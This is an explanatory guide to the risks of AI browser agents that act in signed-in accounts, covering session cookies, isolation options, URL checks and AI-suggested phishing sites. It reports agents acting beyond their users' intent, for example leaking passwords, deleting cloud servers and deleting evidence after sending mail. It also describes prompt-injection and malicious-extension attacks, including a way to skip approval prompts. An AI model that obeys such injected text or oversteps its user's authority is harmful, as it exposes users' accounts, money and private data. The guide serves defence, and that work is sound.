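# Using AI browser agents safely with signed-in accounts and on shared computers

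## How a browser agent comes to act with a person's logins

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser. A person describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it has finished. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity all offer one. Many of these agents work in a browser where the person has already signed in to email, a bank or an employer's systems, so they can do most of what the person can do in those accounts.

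Someone at a shared office computer might ask an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The agent opens the mailbox, finds the message, follows its link to a payment page, fills in the amount and card details, and submits the form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives similar sample tasks, including reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software.

The link may lead to the wrong site. A criminal who copies a supplier's payment page needs only a plausible-looking address, and an agent that accepts the address will type the card number into the criminal's form. A hostile page can also try to send the agent to a device inside the office. Because the agent's browser runs on the office network, it may be able to open the settings page of a printer or router at an address such as 192.168.1.1, which nobody on the open internet can reach directly. After the payment,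 the mailbox and the accounting site may well stay signed in. Whoever sits down at the computer next can then use both accounts, and so can the agent during the next task somebody gives it.

### What the agent sees and does

The agent works in a loop. It observes the current page, its AI model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or opening an address, and the browser carries the action out. The agent then observes the result and repeats the process until the model marks the task complete or the agent stops for the person's input. In the invoice example, one turn of the loop opens the message, another follows the link, and a later one types the amount. The model can run on a different machine from the browser. In Chrome, according to 9to5Google (2026), the clicks and keystrokes happen on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud, so what the agent observes has to leave the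 computer.

An observation can consist of the page's text, its structure, a screenshot, or a mixture of these. The text includes any words that the page's designer has styled so that people won't notice them. The structure is the browser's outline of headings, links, buttons and form fields, much like the one a screen reader uses for a blind person. The agent can use it to identify which box is for the amount, for example. A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person sees it. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI runs in a virtual browser, navigates using screenshots. With OpenAI's extension for Chrome, the model can receive both page text and screenshots, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI also supports "site tools", which are functions that a website offers directly to the agent, such as updating a shopping cart. These also run in the signed-in session.

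The agent may therefore take in more than its user intended. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the company's Claude in Chrome extension takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. If the invoice appears in a mail window beside a message about a colleague's sick leave, the agent captures that message too.

### How a website recognises a signed-in browser

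HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, has no memory: each request reaches the server on its own. Websites make up for this with cookies, small pieces of data that a server gives the browser to store and send back. Mozilla's *Using HTTP cookies* has a basic sign-in in four steps:

1. The person sends a username and password to the server.
2. The server checks them and replies with a cookie containing a session ID, a string that stands for this sign-in.
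3. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the same site.
4. The server checks the session ID each time and, if it is still valid, returns the page as the account's owner should see it.

The password matters only at sign-in. After that, the site relies on possession of the session ID. Under the requirements in *Session Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a session continues because the user's software holds a secret that the service issued at sign-in. NIST prefers this to repeated password prompts, which annoy people into finding workarounds. However, a thief who copies a session ID into his own browser looks to the site like the account's owner.

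A browser agent works inside a browser that already holds the person's login cookie, so it doesn't need to steal the cookie or know the password. When the agent clicks, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for anyone, and the server receives a valid request from a signed-in customer. Some websites detect and block automated browsers, as OpenAI warns users of its cloud browser. But a site that lets the agent in gets no proof of identity beyond the cookie unless it requires a fresh sign-in or a confirmation.

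The usual protections for cookies do not change this, because they guard against copying. A server can mark a cookie HttpOnly, which hides it from scripts running in the page, but the agent never has to read the cookie. NIST also mentions device-bound session credentials, an emerging specification under which the browser uses a cryptographic key to prove that it holds the session secret. That would make a stolen cookie much less useful on another machine, but an agent driving the original browser would still pass the check.

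Access to a person's signed-in mailbox can help an agent get into their other accounts, because other sites send sign-in codes there. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on several browser agents. According to SC Media (2026), one attack made the Claude extension sign in to accounts protected by multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) by waiting for the one-time codes to arrive by email.

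How long a session lasts depends on the site and the browser. A server can give a cookie an expiry date or a lifetime, which is thirty days in one of Mozilla's examples. Web developers usually use "session cookie" only for a cookie with neither, which the browser deletes when its session ends. Even that cookie can last indefinitely if the browser restores its previous session after a restart. The distinction hardly matters to someone at a shared computer, so "session cookie" below means either kind.

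Services can also end a session after a period of inactivity, in case the person has walked away without signing out. An agent weakens this safeguard because, under NIST's rules, activity resets the inactivity timer, and a server that cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the person's will count them as activity. A running agent could keep the accounting site signed in after its user has gone home, up to whatever overall time limit the service sets.

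### Strangers' text and the user's authority

Browsers have long defended against hostile pages by keeping websites apart. They separate pages by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host and port. For example, pages served over https on port 443 from www.example.com and mail.example.com have different origins because their hosts differ, even though the same company may run both.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page of one origin from reading the content of another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a person who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next. The malicious page cannot read the balance or the bank's cookies, even if it embeds the bank's page in a frame, unless the bank explicitly permits it.

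The policy restricts web pages but does not apply to the agent. To pay the invoice, the agent has to read the mailbox and then act on the payment site, carrying information from one to the other. A person would do the same, so the problem is how the agent decides what information to carry and where to take it.

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an AI model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an innocent-looking email or to-do list with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text through the same channel, as words to interpret, so it can mistake one for the other. Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) that the model that plans Gemini's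 actions in Chrome is inherently vulnerable because it is exposed to page content, which it uses to choose its next step. Hostile text can also appear on an honest shop's page, in a customer review or an embedded advertisement.

A browser agent closely fits a pattern that computer scientists have long called the confused deputy, in which a program holds authority from one party, takes direction from another, and uses the authority on the wrong party's behalf. Suppose the invoice email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month's correspondence to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The mail server receives a valid session cookie, and the browser registers an ordinary click on a button. The same-origin policy doesn't block the action because no page has read another page's content. Every check passes because each tests only whether the request comes from the user's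 browser, not whether the user wanted it.

People fall for forged invoices too, but an agent can also be misled by text a person cannot see, such as white text on a white background, or by orders in a product review, which a person would be unlikely to follow. Attackers can also easily mislead an agent remotely. In the Zenity demonstrations that SC Media reported, the hostile text arrived in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. The researchers got Gemini in Chrome to delete rented servers at Amazon Web Services, and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge to open a malicious website. These were staged attacks by specialists, so they show that the agents could be turned against their users, but not how often this happens. Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported to it, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each warn users that their safeguards cannot remove the risk entirely.

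### Four forms of agent, and where each gets its logins

The accounts a browser agent can act in depend first on whose browser it controls. As of December 2026, these agents come in four forms, and several companies sell more than one.

Some agents are built into the browser. Chrome's auto browse, part of Google's Gemini assistant, can reach the same sites as the user, including signed-in ones, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Perplexity's Comet is an entire browser with an assistant that shops, sends email and manages calendars through the owner's accounts, according to *Open Sesame!* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central. Microsoft's Edge has Copilot, and Brave and Firefox also include assistants. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in early 2026 and found that these three browsers gave their assistants fewer powers to act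 than the others did.

OpenAI and Anthropic also build a browser into their assistants' desktop apps. The ChatGPT app's browser keeps its cookies separate from the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Anthropic's browser also starts without the user's logins, but it offers to import cookies from their regular browser. The user can choose which sites to include, but all of them are selected by default, including banks and email. Whatever the user imports or signs in to stays available to Claude in later tasks on that computer, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Importing cookies on a shared computer therefore deserves careful thought.

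An extension adds an agent to a browser the person already uses. Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Chrome extension both work in the existing browser profile, which is a set of cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions, so they start with access to every account that is signed in there. OpenAI recommends its extension for tasks that need a signed-in browser, such as those in Gmail or Salesforce. During installation, Chrome may ask the user to let OpenAI's extension read and change all their data on all websites. The extension then applies its own, narrower rules and by default asks before using each new site.

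Developers can also drive a local browser through automation software. A program such as Playwright starts a browser, or attaches to a running one, and passes on the model's clicks and keystrokes. The agent starts with the logins of whoever has signed in on the browser profile it uses, or with none if the profile is fresh. The developer chooses the profile in the program's settings, and the person whose accounts are at stake may never see that choice. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a similar tool, the Computer plugin in the ChatGPT desktop app, which operates desktop programs through the screen and their controls.

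In the last form, the browser runs on the provider's computers. OpenAI's cloud browser has its own cookies and none of the user's existing sign-ins. When a task needs an account, the person signs in through a separate form that hides the password from the model, and the session persists for later tasks until it expires or the person clears it. A cloud browser is not on the office network, so it cannot reach the office printer directly. However, its session is not stored on the office computer, so clearing that computer's browser data will not end it.

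An agent can also switch browsers in the middle of a task. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can work in the user's own Chrome, on sites where the user is signed in. Google says that if the user shuts the computer before the task is done, Spark may carry on in a remote browser, where it has to wait for the user whenever a site asks for a sign-in.

### The end of ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas was OpenAI's browser, built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. It launched on 21 October 2025, first on macOS (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives the planned dates for its withdrawal as 9 July 2026 for the announcement and 9 August for the shutdown. Atlas therefore lasted a little over nine and a half months, so SC Media's figure of 20 months cannot be right. A later OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT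 Atlas retirement*, confirms that Atlas is gone and gets no more updates, so any copy still on an office Mac no longer receives security fixes.

OpenAI replaced Atlas with two products. It directs people with longer agent tasks to the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app, and people who want help while browsing in Chrome to the extension. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, seems right to read this as a change of strategy by a company that still wants a place in the browser market. The one complete attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out was on Atlas, and the result can't be assumed to hold for the app or the extension, because they handle the user's sessions in different ways.

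## Choosing the browser, profile and accounts before the agent starts

The agent needs only one mailbox and one payment site to pay the invoice. In an everyday browser, it would probably also have access to the bank account, the company's file storage and anything else the person had left signed in. The person can reduce that access before the task starts. Unlike most defences against prompt injection, this one works even if an attacker hijacks the agent, because the agent can't misuse accounts it can't access.

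### Which attacks need a signed-in session

In *Mind the Web* (2025), Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues listed what an attacker needs for each of nine kinds of attack on a browser agent. They built a city-guide website, posted hostile comments on it, and asked four agents to do harmless tasks there, such as summarising a page.

Three of the nine attacks need an active session or stored credentials. They let someone use the agent to read out private messages or bank statements, act in the user's name, or help take over an account. One agent, the Do Browser extension, posted a confession of theft on a Twitter test account. It also uncovered an autofilled Facebook password and sent it to the researchers' server.

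Two more attacks rely on other permissions. In one, Do Browser joined a video call with the camera and microphone on, which works if the user has already allowed the meeting site to use them. In the other, Browser Use read a file from the computer's disk and sent its contents away. Browser Use opens a fresh browser with none of the user's logins, so an empty browser profile doesn't prevent this attack.

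The other four need no special access. A hostile comment can make an agent abandon its task, repeat a step endlessly, go to a site the attacker chose, or give the user a false answer. For example, OpenAI's Operator described New York when the researchers had asked it to summarize their own site. Signing out of everything therefore protects the accounts, but a hostile comment can still make the agent's answer wrong.

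In repeated trials with Browser Use, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Those trials used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long since superseded, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The list of preconditions is more relevant to them because it depends much more on what the browser holds than on how easily the model is fooled.

A 2026 test by the security firm LayerX shows how an attacker can exploit a signed-in session. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, LayerX gave six agents a rigged puzzle whose last step redirected them to the victim's work repository on GitHub, a site for storing code. All six copied login credentials, which were harmless stand-ins, from the repository and sent them to the attacker. If the victim had not been signed in to GitHub, the agents could not have opened a private repository.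 LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Perplexity closed the report without acting, and that Anthropic's attempted fix failed.

### Six ways to limit what the agent can reach

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, attributes the flaws the firm exploited in several products to inadequate isolation. Users can provide some of the missing isolation themselves. The table compares the main options.

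| Option | What the agent starts with | What it can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | All cookies, extensions and open tabs; saved passwords and autofill if the product allows | Act in every signed-in account | Nothing |
| Separate profile | Its own cookies, passwords, autofill and extensions, all empty at first; no tabs from the other profile | Act in any account signed in there | Time spent signing in and setting up the agent again |
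| Guest or private window | No existing cookies or tabs; a private window may still offer saved passwords and some extensions | Use public sites, and any account signed in during the task | Lasting sign-ins; agents that are extensions may not run |
| Logged-out agent mode | None of the user's existing sign-ins; the rest depends on the product | Read public pages, and be misled by them | Everything behind a sign-in, including members' prices |
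| Remote browser | The provider's browser with its own cookies; nothing from the user's computer | Act in accounts signed in there, including during earlier tasks | Existing logins; sites that block automated browsers |
| Dedicated low-privilege account | Whatever else is in the browser where it is used | On that site, only what the account's role permits | Set-up time; many services offer no limited roles |

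For most people, a separate profile is the best starting point. It is free, takes a few minutes to set up, and gives the agent only the accounts someone deliberately signs in to there. It also excludes the everyday profile's extensions, which may include a password manager. SC Media reports that in the Zenity demonstrations, researchers used Perplexity's Comet to steal every password in a user's 1Password account and then change the master password.

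A separate profile isolates only what the browser stores, so an agent running on the office computer may still be able to open local files and reach the office network. A remote browser prevents both but is less convenient. Microsoft's earlier agent, Copilot Actions, ran in a virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres, and Windows Latest (2025) complained that it had no information about the user. A hijacked agent would have lacked that information too. A remote browser loses some of this advantage if it saves sign-ins, because an attack during today's task can then use an account the person signed in to last week.

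The low-privilege account differs from the other options because the website enforces the limit. If accounting software lets a business create a user who can enter bills but not approve them, an attacker who completely controls an agent signed in as that user still can't approve a payment, because the server will reject the request. When Shapira and colleagues reported their attacks, the makers of Browser Use pointed to limited-privilege accounts and lists of permitted domains as part of the solution. Such an account works best in its own profile, because in the everyday profile the agent may be able to reach the owner's full-access login.

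### Where the vendors draw the line

Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from opening adult sites and known sources of pirated content, but says its list probably has gaps. Claude can open banking and other financial sites, but must ask first. The company's advice is much stricter than these controls. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts that contain sensitive company data, and recommends a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It is mostly up to users to follow this advice, because the software may not enforce it. Anthropic's help page lists entering sensitive data both as prohibited for Claude and as an action that needs the user's confirmation, so users can't count on it being blocked.

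How often Claude asks for approval also depends on a setting. In the version of the side panel that Anthropic has been rolling out, the default is "Automatically approve", which means Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something seems to need approval. People who want to see each action first need to switch to "Manually approve". Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict Claude to an allowlist of sites.

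Gemini in Chrome can draw on up to ten open tabs and connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*, so it is worth closing unrelated tabs before a task. Signing out of a site may not keep Gemini out, because users can permit it to sign in through the browser's password manager. Google extended this to its Gemini Spark agent in July 2026, initially only in the United States, as Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports.

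Microsoft says that Copilot in Edge can use the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is, but that it cannot reach autofill data, saved passwords or the wallet. Users can also name sites that Copilot must never visit. These rules make it hard for Copilot to sign in to an account on its own, but they do little to protect accounts where the user is already signed in. Microsoft says the work version also pauses for confirmation before sensitive actions. Another Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, works in a hidden Edge tab with the user's existing sessions, and Microsoft says it has exactly the same access to sites as the user.

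OpenAI's Atlas browser offered a simpler choice, a logged-out mode in which the agent browsed without the user's existing sign-ins. But OpenAI's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent with their own browser, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Now that Atlas is gone, the nearest equivalents are the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app and OpenAI's cloud browser, but each is logged out only until someone signs in. After that, the user has to remember which accounts are signed in.

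### What changes on a shared computer

Suppose a colleague used the office computer and stayed signed in to her webmail. Later, somebody else asks an agent to "find the invoice in my email". The agent opens the webmail site, finds the colleague's inbox, and may well search her messages and reply to one in her name. The mail service will record these actions as hers. If the agent works in a hidden tab, as Copilot Cowork does, the person who gave it the task may not see whose inbox it is using.

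Before starting the agent, the person should open each site the task needs and check which account is signed in. Naming the account in the instructions also helps ("use the mailbox for accounts@...; stop if another one is open"), but only if the agent notices which account is open. A fresh profile is safer because it starts with no accounts signed in.

But a profile doesn't keep other people out. If everyone in the office uses the same Windows or macOS account, anybody can normally open the browser, switch to another person's profile and use their signed-in accounts. They can also open any files saved under that shared account. Each person therefore needs their own operating-system account with its own password, and a separate browser profile inside it for the agent. Where that's not possible, a guest window or a remote browser is better than a profile that stays on the machine.

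Browser sync can also undo the separation, because it copies data between the devices where a person has signed in to the browser. If someone turns it on in the agent's new profile, saved passwords, payment details and extensions from home may appear on the office computer within minutes. Sync should be off in the agent's profile.

### Extensions that can take control of the agent

Extensions are a particular problem on shared machines because one that somebody installed months ago still runs for everyone who uses the same profile. Some are malicious from the start. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions, with more than 260,000 users, that posed as AI assistants while giving a remote server access to the pages people viewed. Several carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" label, so the label doesn't prove an extension is safe.

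A malicious extension becomes more dangerous when a browser agent is installed alongside it. In April 2026, LayerX found that any extension in the same browser could send commands to Claude in Chrome, even one with no special permissions. The flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, arose because Claude's extension accepted messages from the claude.ai site without checking whose code had sent them. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copied private source code, and emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to a stranger before deleting the evidence.

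LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and had a fix on the way, and on 6 May it released a version with additional approval prompts. LayerX called the fix partial because an attacker could start Claude in a mode that skipped the prompts. According to AI Central, the researchers found this in three hours. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. LayerX sold browser security, so it stood to benefit from alarming findings, but it documented this one in detail and Anthropic did not dispute that the original flaw existed.

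In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a related attack on five products: Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. It required an extension with permissions that ad blockers commonly have. According to the consultancy Ankura (2026), the extension sent complete prompts through the channel the agent receives its instructions from, a technique Weizman calls "prompt forcing". The model's defences against hostile web content don't help, because the prompts seem to come from the vendor's own service.

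The vendors responded better this time. Ankura says they have patched the flaws and that it knows of no real attacks. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that Google released its fix in January and Microsoft in early July. All five companies paid Weizman a reward. The largest were $7,000 each from Google and Perplexity, and the smallest was $600 from Anthropic.

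Both attacks require a malicious extension in the same browser, so the agent's profile should have no extensions except the agent and, if the task needs it, a password manager. Updating the browser also helps, since an old copy of Edge or Chrome may still have the flaw. On an office computer, the administrator can force extensions into every profile, so even a new profile's extension list is worth checking.

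### Whether to use signed-in agents at all

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner warned against using AI browsers, SC Media reports. After the Zenity demonstrations, SC Media itself concluded that using any of them is probably unwise, since an agent with a person's credentials can do anything that person can do online. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury wants limits written into the software. He argues that instructions telling a model what not to do are mostly useless, because a clever model will find a way around them.

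In *Future Mode Part 2*, written for Chrome's business customers, Google says it has begun to build such limits (Berschadski, 2026). The browser already applies the employer's access rules, so an agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. Chrome restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, and a separate model blocks actions that don't fit the user's goal. The agent also needs human approval before it completes a payment, finalises a contract or sends a mass email. Zenity's results give this some support. According to SC Media, Chrome with Gemini was the only product that did well, and the researchers couldn't get it to tamper with local files.

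Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combined techniques known to work. That's an impressive result, but the company designed the test itself, and real attackers can invent new techniques and try them as often as they like. Resistance to hostile web pages also offers little protection against a malicious extension that can give the agent orders directly.

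Human approval works well for actions that are rare and easy to recognise, such as a payment, but less well for reading. By the time an agent asks whether it may send an email, it may have gone through the whole mailbox, and there are less noticeable ways to leak what it found. LayerX therefore wants agents to ask before they read anything from a signed-in account. Approval also fails if nobody is there to give it. Shapira and colleagues found it much easier to make Operator post an unwanted comment when the user had said that he was going for coffee and wanted the job handled "end-to-end".

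Gartner's advice seems right for an everyday profile full of valuable accounts, especially on a shared computer. It's too strict for a profile with one low-value account and no unnecessary extensions, if the owner could live with the worst outcome. The vendors' own guidance is similar. Anthropic, for example, advises customers not to use Claude with their bank accounts, medical records or employers' confidential systems.

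### Choosing for three tasks

An agent doesn't need an account to compare the price of printer paper at five shops. A remote browser with no signed-in accounts is the best choice because it also keeps the agent away from the office's files and network. If some shops block it, the user can use an empty profile or a guest window instead. The user won't see members' discounts without signing in. A hostile review could still make the agent recommend the wrong product, so the user should open the recommended shop's page and check the price before buying.

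**Reading one mailbox** requires a signed-in session, which can give the agent a way into other accounts. Signing in to Gmail, for example, usually opens Drive and Calendar as well. The user could create a second mailbox that receives only forwarded invoices and isn't the recovery address for any other account. The agent then works in a separate profile, with sync off and that mailbox as its only login. If an invoice contains a prompt injection, the agent can leak other invoices or send email from an unimportant address. When the task requires the main mailbox, the user should set the agent to ask before every action and stay at the screen.

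Paying a bill is best split between the agent and a person. The agent finds the invoice in the forwarding mailbox and enters the supplier, amount and due date in the accounting software, through an account that cannot approve payments. A person then checks the entry against the invoice and makes the payment in a browser that the agent doesn't use. This takes a minute or two per bill and keeps the bank login out of the agent's reach. Someone who wants the agent to go as far as the payment page should give it a profile signed in only to that supplier's site, use a card with a low spending limit, and press the final button personally after confirming that the page belongs to the supplier.

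## Working out whether a web address belongs to the right organisation

An invoice may contain a link to a page that asks for a card number. That page may be a copy of the real one, so its appearance is poor evidence of who runs it. The address is better evidence, because normally only the owner of a domain name decides which server it leads to. Before the agent enters anything sensitive, it should compare the address with a trusted destination. This is an address that is allowed to receive that particular password or card number, according to a source the attacker cannot alter.

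### The check, step by step

A web address, or URL, can have more parts than people usually notice. It begins with a scheme such as https. After that there may be a username and password followed by "@", then the host, a port number and the path to a page. The host determines whose server receives the data, so the check isolates the host and compares it:

1. Parse the whole URL with a standard parser, ideally the one the browser uses, so that the check and the browser agree about where the address leads. Don't search the text for the bank's name.
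2. Require https and a valid certificate. If the browser shows a certificate warning, stop.
3. Take the host from the parser's result. Ignore any username or password before the "@", which has no effect on which server the browser contacts.
4. Convert the host to its ASCII form. Domain names can include letters from many alphabets, but the internet's naming system handles them in a coded form that begins with "xn--" and uses only plain letters, digits and hyphens. A Cyrillic "о" and a Latin "o" look identical on screen but differ in this form.
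5. Find the registrable domain, the part of the host that someone registers and controls. A raw IP address doesn't have one, so it fails here.
6. Compare the registrable domain with that of the trusted destination. If the trusted site is on shared hosting, compare the whole host instead. Accept only an exact match.
7. Repeat the check after every redirect. Links in invoices often pass through a tracking service first, and a genuine site can forward visitors to a different one. The address that counts is the one in the browser when the agent is about to submit the form.

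Step 5 needs a list because the number of dots doesn't show where the registrable domain begins. In login.example.com it is the last two parts, but in login.example.co.uk it is the last three, because people register names directly under co.uk. Each registry sets its own policy on this, so the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain with help from the registries, records the endings under which people can register names. Browsers use it to stop one site from setting cookies for every other site under co.uk. According to Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses*, they have also used it to highlight the registered domain in the address bar, which helps people do the same check by eye.

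The list also has a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust each other. For example, GitHub lets its users publish pages under github.io but keeps github.com for itself. ICANN's *The Public Suffix List* (2020) points out that some software ignores the private section. Such software would treat everyone with a page under github.io as one organisation. An old copy of the list causes similar mistakes, so the software should update its copy regularly.

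### Nine addresses for one bank

Customers of the fictional Oakmere Bank sign in at login.oakmere.example, so the trusted registrable domain is oakmere.example. The table applies the check to nine addresses. The endings .example and .test, and the numerical address, are reserved for documentation and testing. The domain sitehost.example stands for a hosting company in the list's private section.

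| Case | Address | Parsed host | Registrable domain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine address | `https://login.oakmere.example/` | `login.oakmere.example` | `oakmere.example` | Accept |
| One-letter misspelling | `https://login.oakmore.example/` | `login.oakmore.example` | `oakmore.example` | Refuse: different domain |
| Bank's name as a subdomain | `https://login.oakmere.example.account-check.test/` | `login.oakmere.example.account-check.test` | `account-check.test` | Refuse: different domain |
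| Different ending | `https://login.oakmere.test/` | `login.oakmere.test` | `oakmere.test` | Refuse: different domain |
| Look-alike character (Cyrillic "о") | `https://login.оakmere.example/` | `login.xn--akmere-vqf.example` | `xn--akmere-vqf.example` | Refuse: different domain |
| Bank's name before "@" | `https://login.oakmere.example@account-check.test/` | `account-check.test` | `account-check.test` | Refuse: different domain |
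| Raw IP address | `https://192.0.2.10/` | `192.0.2.10` | None | Refuse: no domain to compare |
| Shared hosting | `https://oakmere.sitehost.example/` | `oakmere.sitehost.example` | `oakmere.sitehost.example` | Refuse: page of an unknown customer |
| Right host over plain http | `http://login.oakmere.example/` | `login.oakmere.example` | `oakmere.example` | Refuse: unprotected connection |

People fall for the subdomain case because they read an address from left to right and see the bank's name first, but they need to read the domain name from right to left to tell who controls it. Language models make similar mistakes. *MalURLBench* (2026) found that 12 models often accepted addresses with a misleading subdomain, path or parameter.

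The last row has the right host but no encryption, so anyone who controls the office router could read the password or replace the page. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents leak credentials, also treats this address as unauthorised and reports that agents that check the host tend to overlook the missing encryption.

### What a padlock proves

A padlock in the address bar means the browser has an encrypted connection to a server with a valid certificate for the domain name in the address. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the server. It doesn't check whether the domain belongs to the organisation named on the page.

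The owner of account-check.test can therefore get a valid certificate for login.oakmere.example.account-check.test without Oakmere Bank's involvement, often free and within minutes. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) lists certificates with embedded brand names among the techniques attackers use to impersonate companies.

One certificate can cover many hosts. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, gives the example of a school district that buys one certificate for all hosts under springfield.k12.or.us. A certificate for everything under k12.or.us would cover many other schools too, and the Public Suffix List helps certificate authorities avoid issuing one that broad. Hosting companies commonly use certificates that cover many hosts for their customers' pages, so a fake bank page on shared hosting may have a padlock as soon as it goes online.

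Requiring a valid certificate makes it very difficult for someone on the network to impersonate the real host. But on an office computer, the employer may have installed its own certificate authority to inspect traffic. The browser then shows a valid certificate even though the employer's equipment can read the connection.

### Where the trusted destination comes from

The best source is usually the user's password manager or a similar vault that stores each login with a web address. Software can read that address directly, and it applies to one specific credential. But if the user first saved the password on a phishing page, the stored address will be the phishing site's.

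A bookmark is good evidence that an address is right if the user checked the address before saving it, but on a shared browser profile a colleague could have changed the bookmark. A previous visit is weaker evidence, because browser history also records visits to fraudulent sites. A previous payment that the supplier acknowledged is much more convincing than a visit.

For a first payment, the user can take the web address from an official document, such as a signed contract or the back of a bank card. An address on the invoice itself isn't reliable, because a forger could have put it there. If the contract doesn't give an address, the user can call the supplier on a number obtained before the invoice arrived.

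The agent should be able to read the list of trusted destinations but not change it. Otherwise a prompt injection could cause the agent to add the attacker's site to the list and then sign in there, and the check would pass.

A link in an email is not a reliable guide to an organisation's real address, because the sender chooses where it leads. Search advertisements have the same weakness, since the advertiser chooses where they lead, and they may appear above the real site. Ordinary search results can also include malicious sites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted 439 malicious domains among the 125,555 that AI and conventional search engines returned, or about 0.35%. The rate was 0.23% for Google's conventional search and 0.42% for Bing's. The queries covered many subjects, so the risk for sign-in pages could be higher or lower.

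### Addresses supplied by an AI model

An agent may get a bank's web address wrong if it relies on memory instead of looking it up. In 2025, the security firm Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to sign in to 50 brands, using ordinary questions such as one from a customer who had lost a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the models supplied 131 host names on 97 domains. The right brand controlled 64 of those domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

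Netcraft reported that the brands didn't control 34% of the host names, but its breakdown shows that this figure is a share of the 97 domains. The models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global companies, which Netcraft attributed to the banks and credit unions appearing less in training data. *AI Chatbots Are Pointing Users to Phishing Sites* (Doyle, 2025) covered the results on 2 July 2025, and the models have long been superseded, so the results are best treated as historical.

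Netcraft later tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that 1.7% of the 2,905 responses contained malicious links, which made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links.

The 34% and 1.7% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show an improvement. The first test counted every domain that the brand didn't control, including harmless ones. The second counted only malicious links and covered large brands, which did better in the first test. One dangerous answer in about 60 is still too many for an agent that will type a password into the page it finds.

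Shopping questions can produce worse results. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test of about 151 brands by the firm Podqi. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that listed a risky shop included a warning against using it. Smaller brands were again the most affected, which matters for invoices because many suppliers are small firms.

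An address that leads nowhere can become dangerous if a criminal registers it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small AI models from 2025 for addresses connected with 913 brands. Its *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) reports that the 2.1 million resulting URLs included about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered. The team monitored the ones that seemed most attractive to criminals and saw criminals register some of them 18 to 51 days after it had predicted their use.

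A blocklist is likely to miss a newly registered domain because the domain has no bad reputation. Comparing the address with a trusted destination rules it out immediately. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to make models invent addresses, and its parent company sells protection against such addresses, so its totals don't show how often an ordinary question produces one.

### Why the comparison belongs in code

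The final step is only to check whether two short pieces of text are identical. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, but a language model may also take into account the meaning of the words in the address, which the attacker chose.

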